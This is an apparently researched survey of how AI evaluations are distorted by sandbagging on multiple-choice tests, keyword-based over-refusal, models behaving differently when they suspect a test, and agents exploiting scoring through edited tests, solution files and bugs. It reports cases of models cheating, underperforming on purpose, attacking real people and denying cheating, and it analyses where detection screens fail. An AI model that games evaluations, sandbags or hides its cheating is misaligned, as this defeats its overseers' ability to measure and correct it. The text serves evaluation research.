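An earlier experiment by Cacioli (2026), reported in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, supports this. Cacioli rotated the options so that every answer moved to a different letter. Llama 3 chose E for 51.2% of the questions before the rotation and 49.9% after it, so its preference depended on the option's position rather than its content. However, it chose the same letter both times on only 37.3% of the questions, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance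 for a position rule.

Splitting the questions by the position of the right answer shows that both position and content influenced the model's choices. After the rotation, Llama 3 was right 72.1% of the time when the answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. Its score on the E questions was well above the 38% it averaged when answering honestly, even though it was trying to do badly. If a tenth of the right answers were at E, the model chose E on only about 47% of the other questions, and the difference between 72% and 47% comes from the content.

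### Why the two screens disagreed

Cacioli also turned the measures into pass-or-fail screens. The first flags a model if its entropy is below 0.90 and more than 40% of its answers are at one position. The second flags it if the correlation is between −0.05 and 0.05. For each model, the screens agreed on three of the six instructions. Most disagreements arose because a model had a strong position habit but still did better on the easy questions. Discarding all its answers because of the habit would lose information about its ability.

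One disagreement, over Llama 3, has a different cause. The model answered I 99.9% of the time, so it was plainly ignoring the questions, but its correlation of 0.07 was just outside the range that the second screen flags. When the model answered honestly, it did worse on questions whose right answer was at a later letter, so those questions more often counted as hard. Always answering I gets exactly those questions right whose answer is I, which produces a small positive correlation even if the model doesn't read the questions. If the second screen treated small positive values as no use of the content, the two screens would agree on four instructions for this model.

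A correlation near zero can also be misleading. A model that skilfully avoids the right answer would do worst on the questions it knows, so its correlation would be positive. If it avoided the right answer on some questions and gave it on others, the effects could cancel out. A negative correlation doesn't show that the model used the question, either. Chandak and colleagues found that a model can score 41% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, so "using the content" may partly mean using clues in the options.

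The vague request exposes a larger gap in the screening. It lowered both models' accuracy by more than eight points, yet neither screen flagged either model. Both models spread their answers across the letters and did worse on harder questions, as a slightly weaker honest model would.

### Difficulty without the model's own honest answers

An evaluator who suspects a model of underperforming doesn't have its honest answers, so Cacioli's second measure can't be used in the situation it is meant for. Cacioli repeated the calculation with difficulty averaged over both models, and the correlations changed by at most 0.03. But half of that average comes from the suspected model, and the other half from a closely related model.

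Difficulty could come from unrelated models instead. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, estimated it from the answers of up to 192 models. They extended the Rasch model from the previous section with a value a for how sharply an item separates strong test-takers from weak ones:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

They then checked whether a model's pattern of right and wrong answers was plausible for its ability. Suppose that a is 1 and a model of ability 0 answers two items, an easy one with a difficulty of −2 and a hard one with a difficulty of 2. The chance of getting only the easy item right is 0.88 × 0.88 = 78%, and the chance of getting only the hard one right is 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.4%. The second pattern is suspicious, even though both give the same score.

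Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this check on 196 harmful requests. Refusing counted as the right answer, and the models were told to be extra cautious because they were being tested. With the false-alarm rate set at 10%, the check caught 90% of the runs in which a model changed its behaviour in only one category, and 97% of those in which it did so only after a certain phrase. When the model became more cautious on every item, the check caught 35%, because its results looked like those of an honest model with a different level of ability. Comparing the model with its own earlier results raised detection to at least 94% in all three cases. Nobody has shown that these rates carry over to knowledge tests, or to models trained to hide what they know.

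The position habit may be peculiar to a few small models. In a pilot with three models, *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) found it clearly only in Llama 3 8B. Qwen 2.5 7B and the even smaller Phi-3.5-mini mostly did not follow the request to underperform, and gave the same answer as before on 61 to 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Phi's mild bias toward J grew stronger in the pilot, but its most common letter in the follow-up was D.

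Qwen and Phi could avoid right answers when the instruction was specific enough. When told to choose the least likely option, Qwen scored as low as 2.4% and Phi 3.0%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. A model has to recognize right answers to avoid them this reliably, so such a low score is informative even without a measure of question difficulty. Stronger models may be able to avoid right answers without such a specific instruction, or miss just enough questions to look weaker, and neither strategy requires favouring one answer letter. No published study appears to have replicated the position results in stronger models.

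## Tests of refusal and good behaviour: reacting to keywords or to signs of a test

Developers also test how a model behaves, for example whether it refuses dangerous requests or keeps to the rules when it has a chance to break them. They want a good score to mean that the model recognizes harm and avoids it. But a model can get the same score through a shortcut, either by refusing any request that contains alarming words or by behaving well only when the situation looks like a test. Graded levels can help expose a model that reacts to keywords, but making the tasks harder does almost nothing to expose one that reacts to signs of a test.

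### Harmless requests with alarming words

A model that refuses every request containing the word "kill" would refuse to explain how to "kill a process" on a computer, which means closing a program. *XSTest* (2023) is an early test for this fault. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), it pairs safe requests that contain such words with unsafe ones, and a model should answer only the safe ones. A keyword rule refuses both, so it scores 100% on the unsafe requests and 0% on the safe ones. The safe requests therefore distinguish the rule from a model that responds to what is being asked.

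*XSTest* attributes unnecessary refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning a model has learned to link words such as "killing" with refusal and doesn't take in the whole sentence. Adding standing instructions that stressed safety made two models refuse more of the unsafe requests, but also more of the safe ones. A test with only unsafe requests would have recorded this as an improvement.

General caution could also explain a gap between the two halves of a pair. Suppose a model refuses 98% of the harmful requests and 20% of their harmless partners. It may be reacting to the words, or it may avoid anything near a sensitive subject. Testing harmless requests on the same subjects, without the alarming words, would help distinguish these explanations. If the model refuses 20% of those too, the words are probably not the cause.

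*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes these older tests of unnecessary refusal as close to saturated for the models it covers, which means they can no longer distinguish between the best models. It also separates refusals that the model writes from blocks by the provider's filters. On OR-Bench-Hard, another set of harmless requests that sound harmful, a filter blocked 17.4% of the requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of the apparent refusals therefore came from the filter. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model reacts to keywords has to exclude the blocked requests.

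### The same harm, stated more or less openly

The keyword rule can also fail in the other direction, when a request is harmful but sounds mild:

| Request | Keyword rule | Good judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, with alarming words | Refuse | Answer |
| Harmful and openly stated | Refuse | Refuse |
| Harmful but only implied | Answer | Refuse |

Openly harmful requests are the easy level, because reacting to keywords and using good judgment both lead a model to refuse them. A model can refuse all of them without being able to recognize harm in any other form.

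Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured refusals at three levels of openness. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three published benchmarks and prepared an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each, all with the same aim. Language models and two human annotators checked that the aim had stayed the same. Google's Gemma-4-31B then received every version eight times:

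| Wording | Answered at least once | Never answered |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| Direct | 11.0% | 89.0% |
| Blunt | 1.9% | 98.1% |

The model answered 9.3% of the requests at least once when they were worded as in the original benchmarks. That figure depends on how openly the benchmark writers happened to phrase the requests, just as an overall score depends on the mix of difficulty levels.

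Counting a request as answered after one success in eight tries makes the rates look high. The share of individual tries that produced an answer could be as low as an eighth of each rate, which is 6.6% for indirect wording. But that share can't be above 1.9% for blunt wording, so the counting method doesn't explain the difference between those two levels. The middle level's position is less certain, and the human annotators were also less consistent in telling direct requests from blunt ones.

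An indirect request might be milder than the original, in which case a model would be right to answer it. Karne therefore had two automatic graders judge the answers against the original request. The model refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer version. For 297 of these (86%), both graders rated at least one answer harmful.

The profile still doesn't prove that Gemma follows a keyword rule. Working out an unstated aim takes an extra inference, so a model with real but imperfect judgment would also refuse less at the indirect level. Karne found that the model's internal signal for harm was weaker for the softer versions. This suggests that the model often failed to register the harm, which fits either explanation. Karne also wrote harmless requests at the same three levels. Refusing the blunt harmless requests more often than the indirect ones would be evidence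 that a model reacts to the wording itself.

The opposite design keeps the wording similar and makes the intent worse. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested OLMo-3, an open model, this way. Across four rising levels of severity, OLMo-3 refused 0%, 17%, 0% and 17% of the harmful requests, and it refused none of the harmless ones. A model with good judgment should refuse more as the intent gets worse. The paper concludes that OLMo-3's refusals depend on surface signs of harm. One refusal among six requests would give 17%, so the differences between levels may be noise, but the low rate even at the top level is informative.

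Gemma's refusals changed a great deal when the wording of a request changed but its aim did not. OLMo-3's refusals hardly changed when the aim changed and the wording stayed similar. Both results are consistent with a surface rule, in which a model decides whether to refuse based on a request's wording rather than its aim. The evidence would be stronger if a single model showed both patterns.

### Good behaviour because of signs of a test

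An alignment evaluation puts a model in a situation where it could act against its developers' or users' intentions, and checks whether it does. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs these tests before models are released. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

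Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two other developers' models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to the overview *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

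The worry is that a model might behave well only when it thinks it is in a test. Let t be the share of cases in which the model takes the situation for a test, and u the share of the remaining cases in which it behaves well. If it always behaves well in what it takes for a test, its score is

t + (1 − t)·u

With t = 0.96, a model that behaves well 90% of the time in situations it believes to be real would score 99.6%, and one that does so only half the time would score 98%, a difference of fewer than two failures in 100 scenarios. The 96% in the AISI finding is not a value of t, because a model can consider that a scenario may be a test without concluding that it is one. But if t were that high, a good score would be weak evidence of how the model behaves when it believes a situation is real.

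### Why harder tasks don't help

An evaluator can collect requests on which a keyword rule fails. The rule "behave well if this looks like a test", however, gives the right behaviour on every item that looks like a test, however many steps the task takes, so its heuristic baseline on those items is 100% at every level. Suppose that t, the share of items that look like tests, stays at 0.96, while u, the rate of good behaviour on the other items, falls from 90% on the easiest tasks to 50% on the hardest. The level profile would fall only from 99.6% to 98%, and an evaluator would reasonably read it as consistent good behaviour.

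Harder tasks can make the problem worse. A scenario with higher stakes, stronger temptation and more convenient opportunities looks more staged, so t may rise with difficulty.

Patterns across items don't help much either. If a model behaves better throughout a test, its results look like those of a better-behaved model, so the check by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues mostly missed models that became more cautious on every item.

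The separating items for this shortcut are situations that the model takes to be real, and the useful levels are therefore levels of realism. Suppose that a model takes a crude version of a scenario for a test 90% of the time and a realistic version 40% of the time, and that it scores 98% and 88%. Both scores give u = 80%:

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88

The second version is a check, because if the two versions gave different values of u, one of the assumptions would be wrong. For instance, the model might not always behave well in tests, or the more realistic version might also be more tempting.

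### Making a scenario more realistic

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) varied realism in this way. In its scenarios, a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. The researchers started with Petri, an open-source tool in which a second language model plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's actions. The second model sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results, so the researchers built a version of Petri that copies the tools and message formats of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

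Models then read pairs of transcripts and tried to pick the one that came from a test. When both contained ordinary programming work, one from real use at AISI and one from the new simulation, most models did worse than chance. The best, a pre-release Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged transcripts from the new simulation less test-like than Petri's in 74% of comparisons. Models were also less likely to mention being tested in the new simulation.

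But the models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from real work. In their explanations, they often cited the high stakes and the sensitive subject. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish suspicion caused by the *environment*, such as a fake-looking tool result, from suspicion caused by the *task*. Better simulation reduces suspicion about the environment, but suspicion about the task "may be unavoidable" because many of the dangerous situations that evaluators care about rarely occur in current use.

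The tests found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. This is somewhat reassuring, but it leaves no difference in sabotage rates to compare across levels of realism. A model could score zero on both versions either because it never sabotages research or because it recognized the test scenario both times.

People's ratings of realism can only partly replace ratings by the models themselves. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), 100 participants with a background in AI rated a set of alignment scenarios 4.10 out of 5 for realism on average. The edge cases that such tests need most scored lower on plausibility, much as the models recognized the sabotage tasks as tests. A scenario that convinces a person may also contain details that a model recognizes from its training data.

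### What prevents a clean baseline

To measure how much a model relies on signs of a test, an evaluator has to compare its behaviour in the same situation with and without those signs. For the boxes and nested clauses in earlier sections, a program could write the version without the cue. Here, that version would have to give the model a real chance to do serious harm, which nobody can responsibly set up. Ordinary use provides many real situations, but few have comparable stakes, so they differ from the test in task as well as realism.

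Evaluators also can't directly observe whether a model recognizes a test. They usually search its written reasoning for mentions of one, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of evaluation may be more common than the company believes. Asking the model afterwards doesn't reliably show whether it suspected a test, because the question itself may prompt the suspicion.

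Petri makes mentions even harder to count because its second model can go back and replay part of a conversation when the tested model becomes suspicious. The final version therefore contains fewer mentions than the earlier attempts, so Souly and colleagues report it separately from the average over all attempts.

They also say that the missing baseline would matter less if the test's tasks were just as common in real use. The model would then be equally suspicious in both settings, so its behaviour in the test would still be representative. This applies to ordinary programming, but hardly to rare emergencies.

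### Does suspicion change behaviour?

A model can consider that it may be in a test and still act as it otherwise would have. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this "evaluation invariance". Souly and colleagues saw something similar in their transcripts, where models often mentioned a possible test, continued the task and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real. If that is typical, a figure such as 96% is weak evidence of whether the test result can be trusted.

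The best evidence for this view is an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), of long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond. It compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas the shortcut would make them do better. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

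So a model's guess about what a test measures may matter more than its suspicion that it is being tested. But the experiment doesn't fully isolate that guess, because describing the objective also tells the agent what the evaluators want, and an agent that simply follows instructions would respond to that too.

A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) points the other way. It used an environment built to tempt agents into cheating and compared runs with and without an opening line in the prompt that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, went from 57% to 53%. The experiment was run over a couple of days on a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated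 on an ordinary programming task with an accidental flaw in its scoring, although it had almost never cheated in most of the environments designed to catch it.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because the line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also told the model what the benchmark measured. That makes the line more similar to OpenAI's statement of the objective than to its bare announcement of an evaluation. The same line hardly changed Fable 5.1's behaviour, so results from older models may not hold for newer ones.

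Anthropic's figures suggest that test awareness affects some of its models' decisions. An automated investigator with access to internal activations reviewed transcripts of Mythos 5.2, and a judge model scored them. The judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema notes, these figures don't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Monitoring can also change what a model writes. OpenAI's agents wrote much less reasoning once they knew a monitor was checking them, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI findings.

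Suspicion of a test can also make behaviour worse. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

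Järviniemi and colleagues therefore distinguish between two beliefs a model may have. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may misbehave more than it would in real use, because it expects no harm to follow, while a model that recognizes a test of its alignment may misbehave less. A single scenario can prompt both beliefs, and the score doesn't show which had more effect. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasoned that nothing was real, since the model in the July incident wrongly believed this.

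## Agent tests: exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task

An *agent* is a language model that works on a task over many steps, for example by running commands and editing files. Agent tests usually end with an automatic check, such as unit tests that run the agent's code and compare its output with the expected values. An agent can sometimes pass the check without doing the task, for instance by changing the check or finding a stored copy of the answer. Researchers call this reward hacking, or exploiting the scoring.

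An agent may do the easy tasks properly and exploit the scoring only when it gets stuck. It may therefore use the exploit more often on hard tasks, even if the exploit works equally well at every level. This differs from the variable programs, where accuracy rose with difficulty because the shortcut worked more often on longer chains.

Suppose that an agent does a task properly with probability s_k at level k. When it can't, it exploits the scoring with probability h, and the exploit always works. Its score is then

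a_k = s_k + (1 − s_k)·h

These are the scores for h = 0.8:

| Level | Done properly | Score | Share of passes that are exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 99% | 4% |
| Medium | 60% | 92% | 35% |
| Hard | 10% | 82% | 88% |

The agent can do just a tenth of the hard tasks, but its score falls only from 99% to 82%, which looks like a robust skill. A high score at the hardest level is therefore a reason to check how the agent got it.

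### Games with a planted weakness

Evaluators usually look for exploitation by reading records of what an agent did, which is slow, or by having another language model read them, which is unreliable. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, instead planted weaknesses so that a program could record every time an agent used one. Their agents played text games and had access to a simulated file system. In the single-player games, the file system could contain a file with the solution, or game code with a bug that let the player get around a rule. Opening the file or using the bug counted as exploitation.

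Three of the games had five difficulty levels:

| Game | What changes | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle (guess a five-letter word) | Guesses allowed | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 15-puzzle (slide numbered tiles into order) | Random moves that shuffle the board | 5 | 15 | 25 | 35 | 50 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 each played ten games at every level, for a total of 750 games. For most models and games, the rate of exploitation rose steadily with difficulty. In one game of Wordle, a model noted that it had only two guesses, found the bug and opened the file with the answer.

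With only ten games per level, the standard error is about 16 percentage points if the true rate is 50%, so a single model's rates in a single game could rise by chance. A rise across most of the models and games is harder to explain by chance.

The rise could have causes other than the agent getting stuck. In the Tower of Hanoi, the bug lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one, which reduces the minimum number of moves for N disks from 2^N − 1 to 2N − 1. With three disks, the minimum falls from 7 to 5, and with seven, it falls from 127 to 13. The exploit therefore becomes more useful as the tower grows, even to an agent that could solve the puzzle properly. Longer games also give an agent more time to come across a weakness. Wordle is a better test in this respect because its harder levels have fewer turns.

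### What else changes the rate

Exploits can also vary in how hard they are to find. In a separate Wordle experiment, Roth and colleagues hid the solution file at six levels of difficulty, from unencrypted in a location named in the instructions to encrypted in a crowded set of folders. Models exploited the file less often as it became harder to find. Qwen and Kimi opened it every time when the instructions named its location, and never when they had to look for it.

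The two kinds of difficulty can therefore cancel out. If the hardest tasks in a test also have the best-protected scoring, exploitation may stay level or even fall as the tasks get harder.

The file counts may also include innocent behaviour. The basic instructions gave the agents access to the files and did not forbid reading any of them, and an agent might reasonably open a file whose location is in its instructions. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity and that a weak model may use a bug by accident. But they think most cases were deliberate, because models often described the exploit in their reasoning and repeated it in later games.

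In runs of ten Wordle games with memory shared between games, models often played several games before their first exploit, but then almost always exploited again. If an evaluator presents all the difficulty levels in one conversation, an agent could therefore, after exploiting one task, go on to exploit easy tasks it would otherwise have done properly. The difficulty experiment avoided this by starting each game afresh.

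Explicitly forbidding exploits lowered the rate for all five models, but not to zero. Raising the stakes had little effect. Claude and Gemini used exploits less often when told they would be replaced if they lost.

Roth and colleagues also ran 12 models on 21 games at fixed difficulty settings, in runs of three games. These are the results for the five models from the difficulty experiment, as the share of runs with at least one exploit:

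| Model | Opened the solution file | Used a bug | Read the opponent's instructions (two-player games) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Codex | 23.6% | 40% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 12% | 50% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8% | 40% | 31.4% |

The models rank differently on each exploit. Gemini used the bugs least but read its opponent's instructions most often, so a low rate for one exploit is weak evidence of a low rate for another. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) extends the method to practical coding and command-line tasks, and tests whether warnings also prevent exploits that they don't mention.

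Roth and colleagues left out the games in which the agent used an exploit and measured skill by the share of the remaining games it won. This overstates skill if agents exploit mainly when they are about to lose. Suppose an agent would win 20 of 100 hard games without an exploit, and uses one in 60 of the other 80. It wins 20 of the 40 remaining games, so its measured skill is 50% instead of 20%.

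### Tasks that contradict their own tests

On a very hard task, a pass may still be genuine. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed this uncertainty by using programming tasks that no agent can pass legitimately. They took tasks from two existing benchmarks and had a language model change the unit tests to contradict the written description. In one task, the right answer for one input is 2, but the changed test requires 3. The instructions tell the agent to follow the description and report any faulty tests, so an agent that follows them will fail.

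A level of unsolvable items has s_k = 0 in the formula, so its score a_k equals h, the rate of successful exploitation, and the ideal score is zero. These items are unsolvable by design, whereas Apple's river-crossing test included unsolvable items by mistake, which made models look worse at planning than they were.

Some tasks had a single altered value, while others had an extra test that contradicted an existing one. Among tasks from SWE-bench, which draws on real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of those with an altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. An agent might take a single altered value as a correction to the description, but two contradictory tests can't both be right. For SWE-bench, the researchers also removed any changed task that could be passed by submitting the original solution or no solution.

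GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the altered-value tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. The agents also had more files and tools in the SWE-bench tasks, so this difference does not show that harder tasks caused more exploitation.

The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often models exploited the tests. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 did so up to 92% of the time with loose instructions, but only 1% with instructions to stop and explain any faulty test. For o3, an earlier OpenAI model, the strict wording reduced the rate from over 85% to 33%.

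GPT-5 exploited the scoring on 54% of the contradictory SWE-bench tasks even under strict instructions. Letting agents end the task by asking for human help reduced GPT-5's rate to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The rate of exploitation therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model.

The impossible tasks also give a rough estimate of how much exploitation might add to an ordinary score. On average, the models passed 83% of the original SWE-bench tasks and 38% of the contradictory ones when they could submit several times. If they exploited the tests equally often on ordinary tasks that they couldn't do, then

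0.83 = s + 0.38·(1 − s)

which gives s = 73%. About ten points of the ordinary score would then come from exploitation. The real figure is probably lower, because an agent that fails an ordinary task often doesn't realize that its solution is wrong, and so has no reason to look for an exploit.

Hiding the tests from the agents nearly eliminated exploitation but also lowered their scores on the original tasks. Scores may have dropped partly because some earlier passes were exploits, but tests also help an agent find real mistakes in its code.

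### Unwinnable games and newer models

Chess against a much stronger opponent is another level at which a proper win is almost impossible. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had models try to beat the chess program Stockfish. OpenAI's o3 exploited the set-up in 88% of its runs and never won a normal game. The earlier o1-preview tried to exploit it in 36% of its runs.

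It is not always clear what counts as an exploit. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra play chess games that were supposed to test "your ability". The model used a chess program in all 20 games and won 19. Hoang then added that the model's own ability meant what it could work out for itself, and the model used the program in none of five games. A pass on an impossible task is therefore clear evidence of exploitation only if the instructions rule out the method the agent used.

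Some newer models have much lower rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This test measures how often a model oversteps its limits, so its rates can't be compared directly with pass rates on contradictory programming tasks.

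Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

On a different benchmark, still in development, peralice found rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5's rate was about seven times its rate in Gray Swan's scenarios. An average over scenarios also can't show whether a model exploits the scoring regardless of difficulty or only when a task is too hard for it.

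### Task length as a measure of difficulty

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, orders tasks by how long skilled people need to complete them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR pays experts to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then fits a curve to each model's results. On a logarithmic time scale, the curve is

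P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β)

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, T is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response curve from the previous sections, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. At t = T, the chance is 50%. If β is 1, it is 67% for tasks half as long and 33% for tasks twice as long.

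Tasks that take people a similar amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Counting exploited runs

METR runs each task six times. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag possible exploits, and several people then review the flagged runs. METR normally counts confirmed exploits as failures. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The estimated horizon depended on how METR counted those runs:

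| Exploited runs count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

One reason for the large differences is that the test has few very long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. If all five took exactly 16 hours and β were 1, horizons of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours would correspond to success rates of 41%, 82% and 94% on these tasks, or about 12, 24 and 28 passes in 30 runs. The shortest and longest horizons would then differ by only about 16 passes.

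Counting exploits as failures underestimates a model's ability if it could have done some of those tasks properly. Leaving exploits out can overestimate it, as in the example of the 100 games, and here it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Counting them as successes measures how often the agent passes by any means. To measure what the agent can do without the exploit, the evaluator has to remove the weakness and run the task again.

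All three methods count undetected exploits as genuine successes. When Zhong and colleagues had language models search records of known exploits, the models caught 86 to 89% of the exploits on LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42 to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. Suppose an agent exploits the scoring in 20% of runs at both an easier and a harder level. If monitors catch 88% of the exploits at the easier level and 55% at the harder one, undetected exploits make up 2.4% of runs at the easier level and 9% at the harder one. Worse detection would make the harder level look easier than it is.

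In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) also found cheating in some apparently successful runs on long tasks. Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

### Recent time-horizon estimates

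Estimates are uncertain even without exploits. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test has few very long tasks and that the times humans need for them are more often guesses. The Decoder reports at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

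ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, studied how uncertainty in the human completion times affects the time horizons. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. By comparison, counting exploits as successes instead of failures multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon by at least 24.

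METR's November update on the test, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of them useful. Human scoring leaves no automatic check for an agent to exploit, but it is slower and depends on the scorers' judgment.

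### Unexpected passes and failures

An evaluator can compare each result with the fitted curve. If a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 1, it has a 4.8% chance of passing a 40-hour task and the same chance of failing a six-minute one. A test with 20 tasks of 40 hours each would therefore normally produce about one pass. Six passes in six runs of the same task are less surprising than they look, because models tend to succeed every time on some tasks and never on others.

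An unexpected pass on a long task may be an exploit. It may also be that the task takes people a long time for reasons that don't affect a model, such as having to look things up, or that the estimate of the human time is too high. The evaluator can read the record of the run, remove any weakness the agent exploited and repeat the task. If the agent still passes, that is evidence of the intended skill.

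Unexpected failures on short tasks can come from faulty test software, a refusal or a token limit that is too low. They can also be exploits that reviewers have re-scored as failures. In that case, the evaluator should fix the weakness the agent exploited and check whether it then passes the task properly. If it does, it exploited the scoring without needing to, and the formula at the start of this section doesn't apply, because it assumes that agents exploit the scoring only as a last resort.

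Passes on long tasks and failures on short ones also make the fitted curve flatter, which lowers β. The horizon for 80% success is T·(1/4)^(1/β). If a model's 50% horizon is eight hours, its 80% horizon is two hours when β is 1 and 30 minutes when β is 0.5. A wide gap between the two horizons can therefore reflect undetected exploits on long tasks or a model that is unreliable on short ones. To tell these apart, an evaluator has to report proper passes, exploited runs and other failures separately at each task length.
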